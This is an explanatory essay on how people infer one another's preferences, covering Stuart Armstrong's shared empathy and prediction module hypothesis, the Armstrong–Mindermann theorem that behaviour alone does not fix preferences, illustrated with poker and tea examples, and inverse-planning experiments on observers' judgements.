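# How people infer one another's preferences: the hypothesis of shared empathy and prediction modules

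## The question, the hypothesis and its seven claims

Preference inference is working out what other people want from what they do. Most of it happens quickly and without much thought. When a man turns red in the face, shouts at someone and throws a punch, everyone who sees it concludes that he is angry and wants to hurt that person. The witnesses infer this from only what they can see and hear, yet few of them would think the conclusion worth arguing over.

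It is hard to justify that conclusion from experience alone. Men who behave like this may generally have turned out to be angry, but observers on those earlier occasions also had only behaviour to go on. Even a man's later admission that he was furious is behaviour that somebody has to interpret. In several online posts in 2019, Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, suggested that people can read each other because they all have much the same evolved equipment for doing so, which supplies what the behaviour leaves out.

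### Wants, beliefs and mistakes

A preference is what a person wants, as distinct from what they do or believe. Suppose the red-faced man mistakes his victim for the thief who robbed him last week. He throws the punch because he wants to hurt the thief and believes that this is the thief. An onlooker who infers his preference from the punch alone will wrongly conclude that he wanted to hurt this particular stranger, when in fact he will be sorry once he learns of his mistake.

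His punch was a mistake, meaning an act that fails to serve the person's own preferences. Mistakes can also come from bad planning, without any false belief. Armstrong's *Humans interpreting humans*, from early 2019, gives the example that drunk people are less rational at carrying out long-term plans. Nearly everyone accepts this and allows for it, so when a drunk man misses the last train, his friends do not infer that he wanted to walk home.

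Anyone estimating what a person wants also estimates, usually without saying so, how well that person's behaviour achieves it, and an error in either estimate will distort the other. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, worry that a machine trained on human behaviour may similarly mistake people's irrationalities for their values and then pursue them. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, points out that people also have many concerns that never show in their actions, and anyone inferring their values has to predict those too.

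Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the general ability to attribute beliefs, wants and intentions to others. Inferring preferences is one part of this ability, and the review *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science* focuses mainly on that part.

Armstrong uses "empathy" to mean only estimating another person's preferences. A confidence trickster who knows exactly what his victim longs for has plenty of empathy in this sense, even if he feels no concern for her. In ordinary speech, empathy also includes being moved by what another person feels. *Against empathy-by-default* uses the word in this ordinary sense when it asks whether the general design of mammalian brains is enough to make someone else's happiness motivating to us.

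### The two modules

The hypothesis grew out of a proof in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) that behaviour alone does not determine an agent's preferences, however many situations one observes the agent in. Many people instinctively reject this result, and Armstrong says he found it counter-intuitive himself. In *Is my result wrong* (2019), he gave a strong argument against it. An ordinary person can watch somebody, form a view of what they want, and then check that view, since the other person will often agree with it and it helps predict what they do next. People therefore seem to infer preferences from behaviour, which the proof rules out.

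Armstrong's reply is that the observer in this argument has help. Each human has, roughly, an empathy module, E, which takes in someone's behaviour and returns an estimate of that person's preferences. Each also has a prediction module, P, which takes E's estimate and forecasts what the person will do. The central claim about E fits on one line:

E_H(h_K) ≈ E_J(h_K) ≈ E_K(ȟ_K)

H and J are people watching a third person, K. The term h_K is the history of K's behaviour in typical circumstances, as an outsider could record it. The subscript on E shows whose module makes the estimate, so E_H(h_K) is H's estimate of K's preferences from K's behaviour, and E_J(h_K) is J's estimate from the same behaviour. The term ȟ_K is K's internal history, which includes the deliberations that only K has access to. E_K(ȟ_K) is therefore K's estimate of his own preferences from his internal history.

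The sign ≈ means "approximately equal", but Armstrong does not define how close the estimates have to be. A reader objected under the post that people overestimate their ability to guess what others want. The reply was that they do, but that humans still agree with each other far more than random agents would, which is a fairly modest standard.

Let K be the man with the red face, H the person he hits, and J a shopkeeper watching through her window. The history h_K contains the flush, the shouting and the punch. H's module returns something like "he wants to hurt me" and J's returns "he wants to hurt that man", which is the same estimate. K has more information, because he also remembers the remark that angered him, thinking of walking away, and deciding not to. When he asks himself what he wanted, he finds that he wanted to hurt H. All three estimates agree, which is all the formula requires.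 H then uses P to forecast a second punch and steps back. J uses P to forecast that nobody will talk K out of fighting, and she calls the police.

H and J have the same evidence, so their estimates differ only in the module used. J and K use different modules and also have different evidence, since K can consult his deliberations and J cannot. Sharing a module would therefore not be enough to make an outsider's estimate match K's own. K's visible behaviour must also reveal most of what matters in his private history. It plausibly does in a street fight, but it may not when someone hides a grudge behind good manners. The phrase "in typical circumstances" has to account for this difference.

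The formula also contains no term for what K really wants. It uses K's estimate of himself instead, because Armstrong locates preferences in people's internal models. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he says that what a person actually prefers, at least at a given moment, is whichever option the person is thinking of as better. These models are small. Someone who would like a friend to come along to the cinema has in mind the film, themselves and the friend, and almost nothing else bears on the wish. Armstrong calls this a partial preference. The wish to hurt H is also a partial preference, and an observer can learn little from it about what K wants from life.

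People can misreport their internal models. Armstrong gives the examples of politics, courts of law and ordinary social lying, where a person says one thing and generally knows that they have something else in mind. "K agrees with H" can therefore mean either that K says H is right or that H's estimate matches what K had in mind. A researcher can usually check only what K says.

### Why the modules should match

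Armstrong writes that evolution is "colossally lazy", so the modules do not vary much from person to person. In *Humans interpreting humans*, he also infers from this laziness that different people use the same type of cognitive machinery to assess each other, and that each person tends to assess others with the machinery they use to assess themselves. He finds it unsurprising that P makes good forecasts, since it evolved together with E. He seems to mean that natural selection favoured pairs of modules that jointly produced good forecasts.

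Armstrong cites no evidence for any of this in the posts. In the Future of Life Institute interview, the host reads out a longer evolutionary story from Armstrong's research agenda, but Armstrong warns that the story is "not true in the sense of accurate".

For these reasons, Armstrong adds a normative assumption to the observed behaviour, meaning an assumption about what people want or how rational they are that the behaviour cannot establish. He assumes that when observer and observed are both human, the observer's models of the other person's preferences and rationality are informative about that person's actual preferences and rationality. With this assumption, we can infer the wish to do harm from the punch. Without it, the theorem still applies. Armstrong concludes that his result and the everyday objection to it are both correct, and that some of his disputes on the subject have been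 matters of emphasis, in which he says that B does not follow without A and the other side replies that A is obviously true.

People also disagree about what sort of thing A is, so the difference is more than one of emphasis. Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, holds that an agent's preferences are an interpretation someone chooses to put on the agent, not a fact about the world. One commenter on *Is my result wrong* instead compared a person's values to the files on a computer. Anyone who could simulate the whole machine would not need to mention files, but thinking in terms of files gives useful rough predictions, and nobody concludes that files are a matter of choice. On this view, a loose assumption is enough to give "values" a workable meaning, such as the assumption that people's acts serve their values better than most other possible acts would. The commenter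 does not claim to have derived this assumption from behaviour.

### Where Armstrong expects them to fail

E and P work well only in typical situations. Armstrong expects them to start failing if people could modify themselves however they liked, or if people created strange new beings such as merged human-AIs. He counts the Star Trek universe as much more typical than seventh-century China, because Star Trek's inhabitants are slight variants or exaggerations of modern humans, while people in seventh-century China thought about society and hierarchy in ways that a modern observer would find very alien. But even seventh-century China is very typical compared with the full range of possible minds.

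The modules are also similar, but not identical, across people and cultures. Armstrong's example is a 1984 study by the psychologist Joan Miller, in which Americans tended to explain behaviour by the person's characteristics, while Indians gave more weight to circumstances.

People who have a module can't necessarily write it down. Armstrong imagines a programmer building a clickbait detector. She collects examples, trains a neural network on them and adjusts it until the results look decent. To choose the examples, she has to judge both that people are likely to click on an article and that they would not really want to read it. The example helps distinguish the two modules because P predicts a click while E judges that readers don't really want the article. The programmer may feel that she is only debugging, but she is putting her own judgements into the system. Armstrong expects the result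 to carry over badly to new situations and sometimes to other people. When a reader asked how he knew, he cited Moravec's paradox, that things people do easily can be very hard to program, and added that chess masters did not find it easy to write chess programs.

### What "module" means here

Armstrong uses the word "module" loosely. He says that humans "roughly" have empathy modules, and in other posts he writes of "cognitive machinery" or, in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, of "empathy machinery". He does not say in these posts where E is in the brain, or whether it is one mechanism or several working together. For his argument to work, each person must have something that turns behaviour into estimates of preference, and it must be much the same in everybody.

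It also requires E to contribute information that an observer could not get through intelligence alone, which is its most substantial commitment. Armstrong argues that, for an observer without the machinery, the simpler explanation of human behaviour is that everyone is fully rational. Such an observer would conclude that the drunk man who missed his train had wanted to miss it.

Philosophers and psychologists often use "module" in a stricter sense. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor described modules as systems that deal with one kind of input, work fast and automatically, and have a fixed basis in the brain. Most importantly, they are encapsulated, meaning they cannot draw on the rest of what a person knows. In a familiar visual illusion, for example, two equal lines with arrowheads pointing in opposite directions still look unequal to someone who has just measured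 them. Judgements about what people want do not generally work this way. Once the shopkeeper learns that a film crew is working on the corner, she immediately stops thinking that the red-faced man wants to hurt anybody. Fodor doubted that this kind of thinking, which can draw on anything a person knows, was modular. Armstrong can agree with him, because the formula does not require E to be encapsulated.

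Some writers have doubts about the looser idea too. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, the AI company Conjecture complains that empathy researchers tend to assume, without saying so, that anything so complex must be a special module that evolved separately because it was useful. A commenter on *Is my result wrong* accepted Armstrong's theorem but thought the explanation was much more fundamental than an empathy module. In the commenter's view, people approach everything assuming they already know what the world looks like, and their assumptions about other people are one instance of this habit.

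### Simulation and theory

The hypothesis does not fit neatly on either side of an older dispute about whether people understand one another through simulation or theory-based inference. Simulation means running one's own decision or feeling processes on another person's situation. For example, H imagines hearing the remark that K heard, notices an urge to hit somebody, and infers that K has the same urge. Theory-based inference means applying general knowledge of how people behave, without using oneself as the model. For example, H knows that people who go red and shout are usually angry, and would know this even if he had never lost his temper.

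Armstrong's claim that people assess others with the machinery they use to assess themselves does not imply that they simulate others, because that machinery may not be what makes their own decisions. For example, a woman might hold a general theory of human behaviour and apply it to herself ("I always snap at people when I'm tired, so I probably didn't mean it") as readily as to her neighbours. She would be using the same machinery for both, as Armstrong says, without simulating anyone.

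### The seven claims

Armstrong's hypothesis, which he presents as a single idea, contains at least seven claims. Evidence for one of them often doesn't support another.

1. Necessity: behaviour alone does not fix preferences, so anyone who infers preferences from behaviour must add assumptions.
2. Two-stage structure: E estimates what a person wants, and P uses the estimate to forecast what the person will do. The alternative is that people forecast directly from past behaviour, with no estimate of wants in between.
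3. Reuse: people assess others with the machinery they use to assess themselves.
4. Evolved origin: E and P are products of natural selection, and people share them for that reason.
5. Accuracy: an observer's estimate matches the person's own account, and forecasts based on it tend to come true.
6. Observer agreement: two people who watch the same behaviour arrive at similar estimates of what lies behind it.
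7. The limit to typical circumstances: the modules fail when the person or the situation is far enough from the ordinary human case.

The necessity claim needs a proof. The other six are about how humans happen to be built and how well they infer preferences, so only observation can settle them. Some of these six could be true while others are false. Everyone might agree about K and be wrong, because a bias in a shared module would affect everyone. People might also agree without an evolved module, if growing up among other people teaches them all much the same lessons. Even accuracy can be tested against either what people choose or what they enjoy, and the results may differ. A sister who can always predict what her brother will order may know his habits but have no idea whether he enjoys the food.

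## Alice at the poker table: why behaviour alone does not reveal preferences

Alice and Bob are the last two players left in a hand of Texas hold'em. Alice has four tens, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two cards that would give him a straight flush. He has played very confidently throughout the hand and has just raised. Alice has no money left to raise him back, so she can only call or fold, which would mean giving up the hand. She calls, which means she matches his bet and they compare cards.

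Most onlookers would say that Alice calls because she wants Bob's money and thinks she has the better cards. Armstrong's *Poker example*, which he credits to Xavier O'Rourke, adds a second explanation. Alice may not care about money tonight. She would rather take Bob home, and she thinks that winning at poker will make him more receptive. She has also concluded from his confidence that he probably has the two cards, so she calls in order to lose.

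Whether Alice wants money or Bob, she could call or fold, depending on whether she expects to win. If she wants money, she calls when she expects to win and folds when she expects to lose. If she wants Bob, she does the reverse. Her call therefore rules out two of the four combinations of preference and belief, but we still can't tell from it what she wants or what she believes.

Asking Alice what she wants would not settle the question. Armstrong points out that people have strong reasons to mislead others about sexual desire and poker strategy, though Alice might also be honest, or be double-bluffing. A reader of the post added that she may not know what she wants, and that if she goes home with Bob she may decide afterwards that he was what she wanted. Her other behaviour that evening is also ambiguous. She may have played hard to win the earlier hands because she thought Bob would enjoy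 a final victory over a worthy opponent. If she leaves with him, she may be consoling herself for losing the money.

Armstrong thinks it is unclear whether a more realistic version of the example would be any easier to solve. If Alice could also raise, for instance, an onlooker would have more behaviour to go on but also more explanations to consider. Alice might raise to trick Bob into folding, or she might partly want the money and partly want Bob.

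### The Alice who is not human

Armstrong later conceded that observers could largely resolve the puzzle if they saw Alice in other situations. They could see how she responds when Bob flirts with her, hear what she confides to her closest friends, or watch what she does after glimpsing his cards. Folding after seeing his straight flush would show that she wants the money.

Now imagine another Alice, who wants Bob but does exactly what the money-loving Alice would do in every situation. She folds when she sees the straight flush. She ignores Bob's flirting and tells her closest friend that she finds him dull. Everything she does works against what she wants, and she never corrects it. No observation could distinguish her from the money-loving Alice, because the two never act differently.

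Hardly anybody would take this explanation seriously. Armstrong says that such an Alice is a perfectly plausible agent, but not a human one according to our models of what being human means. People who want someone sometimes act against their own interests out of shyness or pride, but they don't do so on every occasion for their whole lives. Alice's observers assume this before they start watching, which is why her behaviour away from the table seems to settle the matter.

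The two Alices at the table had different beliefs about Bob's cards, and each acted sensibly on her beliefs. The non-human Alice may have perfectly accurate beliefs, but she turns her preferences into actions in a strange way.

### Policy, planner and reward

In their proof, presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2018, Armstrong and Mindermann treat this link between wants and acts as a separate object. A policy, π, describes what an agent does in every situation. A reward function, R, represents the agent's preferences by giving each act in each situation a value between −1 and 1. A planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy and includes all the agent's biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. An agent with planner p and reward function R has the policy p(R).

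An observer sees only the agent's policy, π, and wants to recover the planner, p, and the reward function, R. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π, meaning that an agent with those wants and that way of choosing would behave exactly as observed. The paper makes the observer's task as easy as possible by assuming that the observer already knows the whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise, so further observation would not help.

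The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives meets this condition. Any behaviour is therefore compatible with any set of preferences.

The same point has a form in terms of probability. To judge how well a reward function explains a policy, an observer needs to know how likely that policy would be if the agent had that reward function:

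P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) P(p)

The sum runs over all planners, and P(p) is the probability the observer assigned to planner p beforehand. Without some view about P(p), the observer can't calculate the left-hand side and so can't compare reward functions. Armstrong and Mindermann treat this as an instance of David Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without extra assumptions.

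A 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues indicates how badly someone can do when acting on the agent's behalf without knowing the reward function. Their regret is the difference between the reward they could have obtained for the agent and the reward they did obtain. Whatever they do, their regret is at least half of the worst possible regret under some reward function consistent with the agent's behaviour. A peer reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper thought that this part added little to Everitt's work, and that the paper's main contribution was its argument that simplicity doesn't help.

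### A woman who always picks tea

An example shows what the unwanted explanations look like. Ruth always picks tea over coffee. At home she has good tea. At work the tea comes from a machine and is awful, while the coffee is rather good, but she still picks tea. Most people would say that Ruth likes tea, but that at work she picks it out of habit and would enjoy the coffee more.

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three other pairs, which they call degenerate, that are compatible with any policy. Applied to Ruth, they look like this:

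| Pair | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | How Ruth chooses | What she picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (p_π, 0) | 0 | 0 | Tea, whatever the rewards are | Tea |
| (p_g, R_π) | 1 | 0 | The drink with the highest reward | Tea |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | −1 | 0 | The drink with the lowest reward | Tea |

In the top row, Ruth wants nothing. Her planner is p_π from the proof, which returns her policy whatever the reward function, so her choice of tea is a sort of reflex.

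In the middle row, Ruth is perfectly rational. The reward function R_π gives a value of 1 to whatever she in fact does and 0 to everything else, and p_g is a "greedy" planner that picks the act with the highest immediate reward. Ruth wants tea in this explanation, as she does in the ordinary one, but R_π also gives the awful tea at work a value of 1 simply because she picks it. She can't make a mistake on this account. If she complains about the tea afterwards, complaining has a value of 1 too.

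In the bottom row, Ruth hates tea and invariably picks what she hates.

These pairs are crude, but another one isn't. In the ordinary explanation, let's say tea is worth 0.8 to Ruth at home and coffee 0.3, while at work tea is worth 0.1 and coffee 0.4. Her planner follows her domestic habits, so even at work she picks the drink that is worth more to her at home. She therefore picks tea everywhere, which is a mistake at work.

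We can also reverse the sign of every value, so that tea at home is worth −0.8 and coffee −0.3, and reverse the planner, so that Ruth picks the drink with the *lower* value at home. She still picks tea everywhere. The paper defines the negative of a planner by −p(R) = p(−R), so −p(−R) = p(R) = π. If (p, R) fits Ruth's behaviour, (−p, −R) therefore fits it equally well. The reversed pair is as detailed as the ordinary one, but it reverses which of her choices are mistakes. It implies that she would do better with coffee at home and that the awful tea at work is her only correct choice.

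### Why simplicity does not help

Several theories often fit the same data, and scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Someone might hope to use this rule to dismiss the strange accounts of Ruth.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure a thing's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Suppose the shortest program for a person's whole policy is a million bits long. Any compatible pair (p, R) becomes a program for that policy once we add the instruction "apply p to R". If this instruction takes 20 bits, every compatible pair must be at least 999,980 bits long, because a shorter pair would give a program for the policy of less than a million bits.

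The degenerate pairs are very close to this minimum. Writing down (p_π, 0) requires the program for the policy, an instruction to ignore the reward, and a reward of zero, which together might come to 1,000,030 bits. The other two need only slightly different additions. The pair (−p, −R) isn't necessarily near the minimum, but it needs only a couple more minus signs than (p, R), so the reversed explanation is about as long as the ordinary one.

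All of this depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the ordinary explanation of Ruth is the single symbol "0" and every other explanation is very long. The paper excludes such languages by requiring that a few basic operations, such as changing a sign or picking the highest value, have short programs. Under that requirement, it proves the results about the degenerate pairs and the reversed pair.

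Physicists also have theories that no observation could tell apart, and this rarely bothers them. Armstrong's *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes a rival to general relativity in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as Einstein's equations require. The rival is worse because it is more complicated, but it gives all the same predictions. With preferences, the choice between such theories matters because people act on the one they accept. When Ruth visits, a host who accepts the ordinary account of her preferences brings her tea, one who accepts the reversed account brings her coffee, and one who thinks she wants nothing needn't bring her a drink. In a more alarming case from a commenter on the post, an adviser might explain someone's avoidance of heroin as a mistake, on the grounds that the person would be happy and want more after trying it.

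### The part that remains a conjecture

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the ordinary explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones. They cannot formally define a "reasonable" pair, and use the word to mean one that is compatible with human judgements about rationality. They say a formal definition would probably already solve the problem.

They offer three considerations in its favour. First, a reasonable account of somebody's mistakes contains a lot of detail. In an experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers, which were irrelevant, changed how much those people would pay for goods. A full account of one buyer would have to include the size of this bias and the reason it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, much of this detail doesn't seem to come from the behaviour itself, since judgements of what is rational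 vary between cultures, between people, and even within one person depending on the order of the questions. Third, people have thought about rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule for inferring wants from behaviour.

A critic of the paper replied that these considerations mostly show that the reasonable pair is complex, but the conjecture requires it to be more complex than the *simplest way of producing the same behaviour*. Perhaps the simplest way uses the reasonable pair. If Ruth's brain values drinks and then follows habit, the shortest program for her behaviour may do the same. The degenerate pairs all contain a program for her behaviour, so they would then contain the reasonable pair and be slightly longer than it. The critic added that physicists haven't finished searching for the laws of nature either, and few people conclude that simplicity is useless in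 physics.

Armstrong answered that a reasonable pair must specify both the behaviour and how far the person falls short of their own wants in every situation. This second part is trivial in the degenerate pairs, where it is the same in every situation, and very intricate in the reasonable one. There might be a simple way to calculate it from behaviour, but nobody has found one. This failure seems to me weaker evidence than Armstrong suggests, since nobody has ever had a complete record of a person's behaviour to try a method on.

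Even if the conjecture is false, we could not use simplicity to determine whether Ruth likes tea or hates it. The ordinary account of her would be among the simplest available, but so would its reverse, because the result about (−p, −R) does not depend on the conjecture.

### Normative assumptions

Normative assumptions remove the unwanted pairs. Assuming that Ruth wants something excludes the top row of the table, and assuming that she usually picks what she likes excludes the bottom row and the reversed pair. Assuming that she sometimes acts out of habit allows for her mistake at work.

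A commenter on Armstrong's *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* proposed just two such sentences, that human values are simple and that human behaviour is quite good at fulfilling them. Armstrong replied that an observer using these would get the values wrong, because requiring values to be simple favours the conclusion that people have none. The commenter accepted this, but thought the inferred values would at least be correlated with the right ones and could be refined from there. Armstrong disagreed, and neither of them had a test to settle it. He has said elsewhere that excluding the three degenerate pairs takes only two bits of information, but that slightly less degenerate ones then take their place. Excluding all of those too would more or less require writing out the reasonable pair by hand.

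Researchers who build systems that learn from people face the same requirement. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites the theorem when it warns that one generally can't robustly identify rewards from demonstrations. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) note that any method that approximates a person's reward function from feedback assumes some model of human preferences, whether or not its designers state it. They tested whether they could influence people to express preferences as a chosen model assumes.

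### Whether people share their assumptions

People reach definite conclusions about each other, even though the theorem applies to them as much as to machines. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must use "shared priors, beyond simplicity, that are not learned from observations", where a prior is an assumption that an observer brings to the evidence. The shared modules in Armstrong's later posts come from this inference, which goes further than the theorem.

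The theorem implies that each observer who settles on one account of Ruth has assumed something, but not that two observers have assumed the same thing. That conclusion needs the further premise that they agree about her. The paper asserts that human judgements are often correlated, but doesn't measure how often or how closely, and a reviewer complained that it had no human participants. The paper also relies on disagreement between observers when it argues that reasonable pairs are complex. People may well agree on most cases and disagree on some, but then it matters how much they agree, and only experiments can show that.

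Two observers could agree completely about Ruth and still be making different assumptions. One might assume that people usually like what they pick, and the other that people usually like what their parents drank. If Ruth picks tea and grew up in a tea-drinking family, both will conclude that she likes tea. They would have to agree across many varied cases before it became likely that they shared many of their assumptions.

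The theorem shows that the priors are "not learned from observations" in the sense that nobody could justify them by behaviour alone. The phrase could also mean that people don't acquire them by growing up among other people, but that is a claim about childhood, which doesn't follow from the proof. A girl whose mother tells her "your brother is crying because he wants his bear" may learn to interpret crying from many such remarks. To do so, she has to take the remarks as true reports of what her brother wants, and she can't have established that from behaviour alone. She must therefore start with something, but it might be as little as a tendency to believe her mother, which would also help her learn the names of animals.

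So the theorem doesn't show that natural selection produced the priors, or that they belong to a module, since an observer might hold them as general beliefs, like beliefs about the weather. It also doesn't show that they involve empathy, even in Armstrong's narrow sense of a special faculty for estimating preferences. A market researcher could enter the assumption "people usually pick what they like" into a spreadsheet without using such a faculty.

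The theorem weakens one familiar argument for the accuracy of these priors. Every compatible pair predicts the same behaviour, so a correct prediction does not show that the predictor has understood what someone wants, though people often take it as a sign of this. A friend who correctly predicts that Ruth will pick tea has not shown that she likes it.

### Veedrac's objection and the preference stance

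Veedrac, another commenter on *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning*, accepted that (p, R) and (−p, −R) are about equally simple as descriptions, but doubted that this tells us much about real people. Suppose a chess program gives winning a high score and picks the move with the highest score. If a programmer reverses all the scores and has the program pick the lowest, it makes the same moves. If the reversed program then runs on a computer whose hardware uses the opposite convention for plus and minus, the same wires carry the same signals as when the original program ran on an ordinary computer, so the two programs are different descriptions of one physical process.

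Veedrac then argued that two equally simple descriptions may correspond to physical systems that aren't equally simple. On a map, calculating a route downhill is as easy as reversing all the heights and calculating a route uphill. With real mountains, a system that goes down can be much simpler than one that climbs an upside-down mountain. Veedrac suspected that experience has a similar asymmetry, since people avoid misery because it is bad. If so, a person who competently pursues good experiences could be physically simpler than one who incompetently pursues bad ones. Veedrac called the original argument "pretty sketchy" and admitted it doesn't explain why a species couldn't evolve to maximise its own misery.

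Armstrong's full reply, *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, compares his view with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of the intentional stance. Someone who takes the intentional stance towards something treats it as a rational agent, works out what beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act on them. To predict the result of a game of Go against the program AlphaZero, it is better to assume that AlphaZero is trying to win than to take the physical stance, which treats things as matter obeying physical laws. The physical stance is better for predicting where a planet will be next year.

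Armstrong's preference stance also treats the object as having preferences, but it doesn't assume that the object is rational in pursuing them. He grants that Dennett can accommodate a good deal of irrationality by adjusting the beliefs he attributes. The main difference is that people take the intentional stance to predict behaviour, and the preference stance to find out what someone wants and perhaps help them get it. They can check a prediction against what happens next, but a correct prediction doesn't show that they have identified the right preferences, because the reversed account of Ruth predicts her behaviour perfectly.

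On this view, the ordinary way of interpreting other people's behaviour seems natural because humans already have the machinery for it. Armstrong points out that people have also applied this machinery to the weather and explained it by gods. "Thor is angry" feels like a simple explanation of thunder, but it is far more complex than electromagnetism if one has to define anger. He says that ordinary explanations of human behaviour also feel simple but are complex when spelled out.

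This did not satisfy Veedrac, who had already agreed that reward functions are interpretations. They disagreed about whether an interpretation's complexity has to match that of the thing interpreted, and Armstrong ended by saying he was confused and couldn't follow. Armstrong's reply seems to miss the point. If misery is bad in itself, a fact about Ruth makes one account of her correct, whatever stance anyone takes.

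But that fact would not be about her behaviour. An observer would have to know what Ruth's experiences are like, or which states of her brain produce them, so the objection does not refute the necessity claim. Armstrong also thinks that looking inside an agent can help, since he holds that two algorithms with identical outputs may have different preferences. An observer who looks inside still has to decide which parts count as wants, and Petersen (2020) writes in *Machines learning values* that it is unclear how anyone could determine a system's values from its physical or computational structure. Veedrac would regard the missing link between structure and values as something to discover about experience, while Armstrong regards it as an assumption that people choose to make.

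### Whether computers have files

The commenter on *Is my result wrong* who compared values to computer files also objected to the proof itself. The commenter argued that the mathematics never connects "values" with anything observable, so unsurprisingly, observation can't reveal them. One could change a few words and prove in the same way that computers have no files. Someone making either argument would start out unsure how an exact description relates to an approximate one, and mistakenly end up confident that the two are unrelated.

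The theorem shows only that behaviour fits any values equally well, not that people have no values. With that correction, the comparison works rather well, and it supports Armstrong more than the commenter intended. If every 1 on a disk became a 0 and every 0 a 1, and the computer's file viewer reversed them again before showing anything, the user would see the same documents as before. What is on the screen therefore doesn't determine what is on the disk, just as Ruth's choice of tea doesn't determine what she likes.

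This causes no trouble as long as the disk stays in the same computer, but if the user moves it to another machine with an ordinary viewer, the documents turn into nonsense. Something similar happens when a host tries to give Ruth what she wants. The host estimates her wants and acts on that estimate using their own planner, so they serve her the wrong drink because of an error that her own planner had always cancelled out.

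The commenter's loose assumption is that people's acts serve their values better than most alternatives would. This rules out the reversed account of Ruth, though the commenter admitted that one would still have to say what counts as an alternative. Armstrong does not object to assumptions of this kind. In the same post, he says the remaining disagreement is between moral realists, who think such an assumption is true because it agrees with our intuitions, and people like him, who think we choose to accept it because it agrees with them.

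## Observers watching simple choices: how people work back from an act to a preference

Psychologists have written precise, testable versions of the loose assumption that people's acts serve their values better than most alternatives would. In their experiments, observers watch somebody choose and then judge what that person wants. The researchers compare these judgements with the output of a mathematical model built explicitly on this assumption.

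Inverse planning is the method of inferring preferences by asking which ones would have made the observed act a sensible choice. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compare it with vision. A graphics program turns a description of a scene into an image, and a person who sees the image works back to the scene. Similarly, planning turns wants into acts, and an observer works back from the acts to the wants.

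Under the hypothesis, people forecast each other's behaviour in two stages. E estimates what someone wants, and P uses that estimate to predict what they will do. These experiments support the idea that observers estimate wants, but they also suggest that E and P may not be separate.

### Two cafés

A woman leaves her office, passes café A, 1 minute away, and walks on to café B, 3 minutes away. Suppose an observer knows that her liking is 4 units for one café and 0 for the other, and at first thinks each is equally likely to be her favourite. The utility of going to a café is her liking for it minus the minutes it takes to get there.

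The observer also needs a rule for how she chooses. Many models use the softmax rule:

P(a | R) = exp(β × U(a)) / Σ exp(β × U(a′))

Here R is what she likes, U(a) is the utility that act a has for her, and the sum runs over all the acts open to her. The rationality parameter, β, measures how reliably she picks what is better for her. If β is large, she almost always picks the best option. If it is 0, she picks at random, and if it is negative, she tends to pick the worse option.

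Bayes' rule then turns the softmax rule around:

P(R | a) = P(a | R) × P(R) / Σ P(a | R′) × P(R′)

P(R) is the probability the observer gave R before the walk, and P(R | a) is the probability afterwards. The sum runs over all the hypotheses about what she likes, and here there are only two.

| | She likes B by 4 and A by 0 | She likes A by 4 and B by 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of going to A | 0 − 1 = −1 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
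| Utility of going to B | 4 − 3 = 1 | 0 − 3 = −3 |
| Probability that she goes to B if β = +1 | 0.881 | 0.002 |
| Probability that she goes to B if β = −1 | 0.119 | 0.998 |

An observer who assumes that β is +1 calculates the probability that she prefers B as 0.881 / (0.881 + 0.002), or about 0.997. One who assumes that β is −1 calculates it as 0.119 / (0.119 + 0.998), or about 0.107, and concludes that she probably prefers A. Both saw the same walk and started with the same priors, so their conclusions differ only because they made different assumptions about her rationality. The ordinary and reversed accounts of Ruth's tea differed in the same way. An observer who assumes that β is 0 learns nothing about her preference from the walk and stays at 0.5.

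Walking time matters too. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2016) propose in *The Naïve Utility Calculus* that people implicitly assume, from a young age, that others choose the goals and actions with the greatest rewards relative to their costs. If the woman always picks the best option, passing A shows that she likes B at least 2 units more than A, because reaching B takes her 2 extra minutes. Stopping at A would have been less informative, since she might slightly prefer B but not think it worth the extra walk.

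An observer therefore has to know what lowers her utility. If she enjoys walking, so that each minute adds to her utility, the probability that she prefers B falls from 0.997 to 0.89. According to Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, people use the same kind of reasoning to judge each other's character. A coworker who walks to B in the rain to fetch somebody else's coffee seems friendly largely because the walk is unpleasant.

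### Sweets and electric shocks

Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, tested whether observers reason in this way about simple choices. They gave 85 students at Carnegie Mellon University 47 cards, each showing a choice that an imaginary person had made. About half the students saw choices between bags of sweets, and the rest saw choices between sets of electric shocks to different parts of the body. The chosen option always included a particular sweet or shock, labelled X. The students ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked sweet X, or by how well the person seemed to tolerate shock X.

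On one card, the person picked a bag with only X over a bag of four other sweets, which is strong evidence that they like X. On another, the person picked a bag with X and three other sweets over a bag with a single sweet. This is weak evidence that they like X, because almost anybody would rather have four sweets than one.

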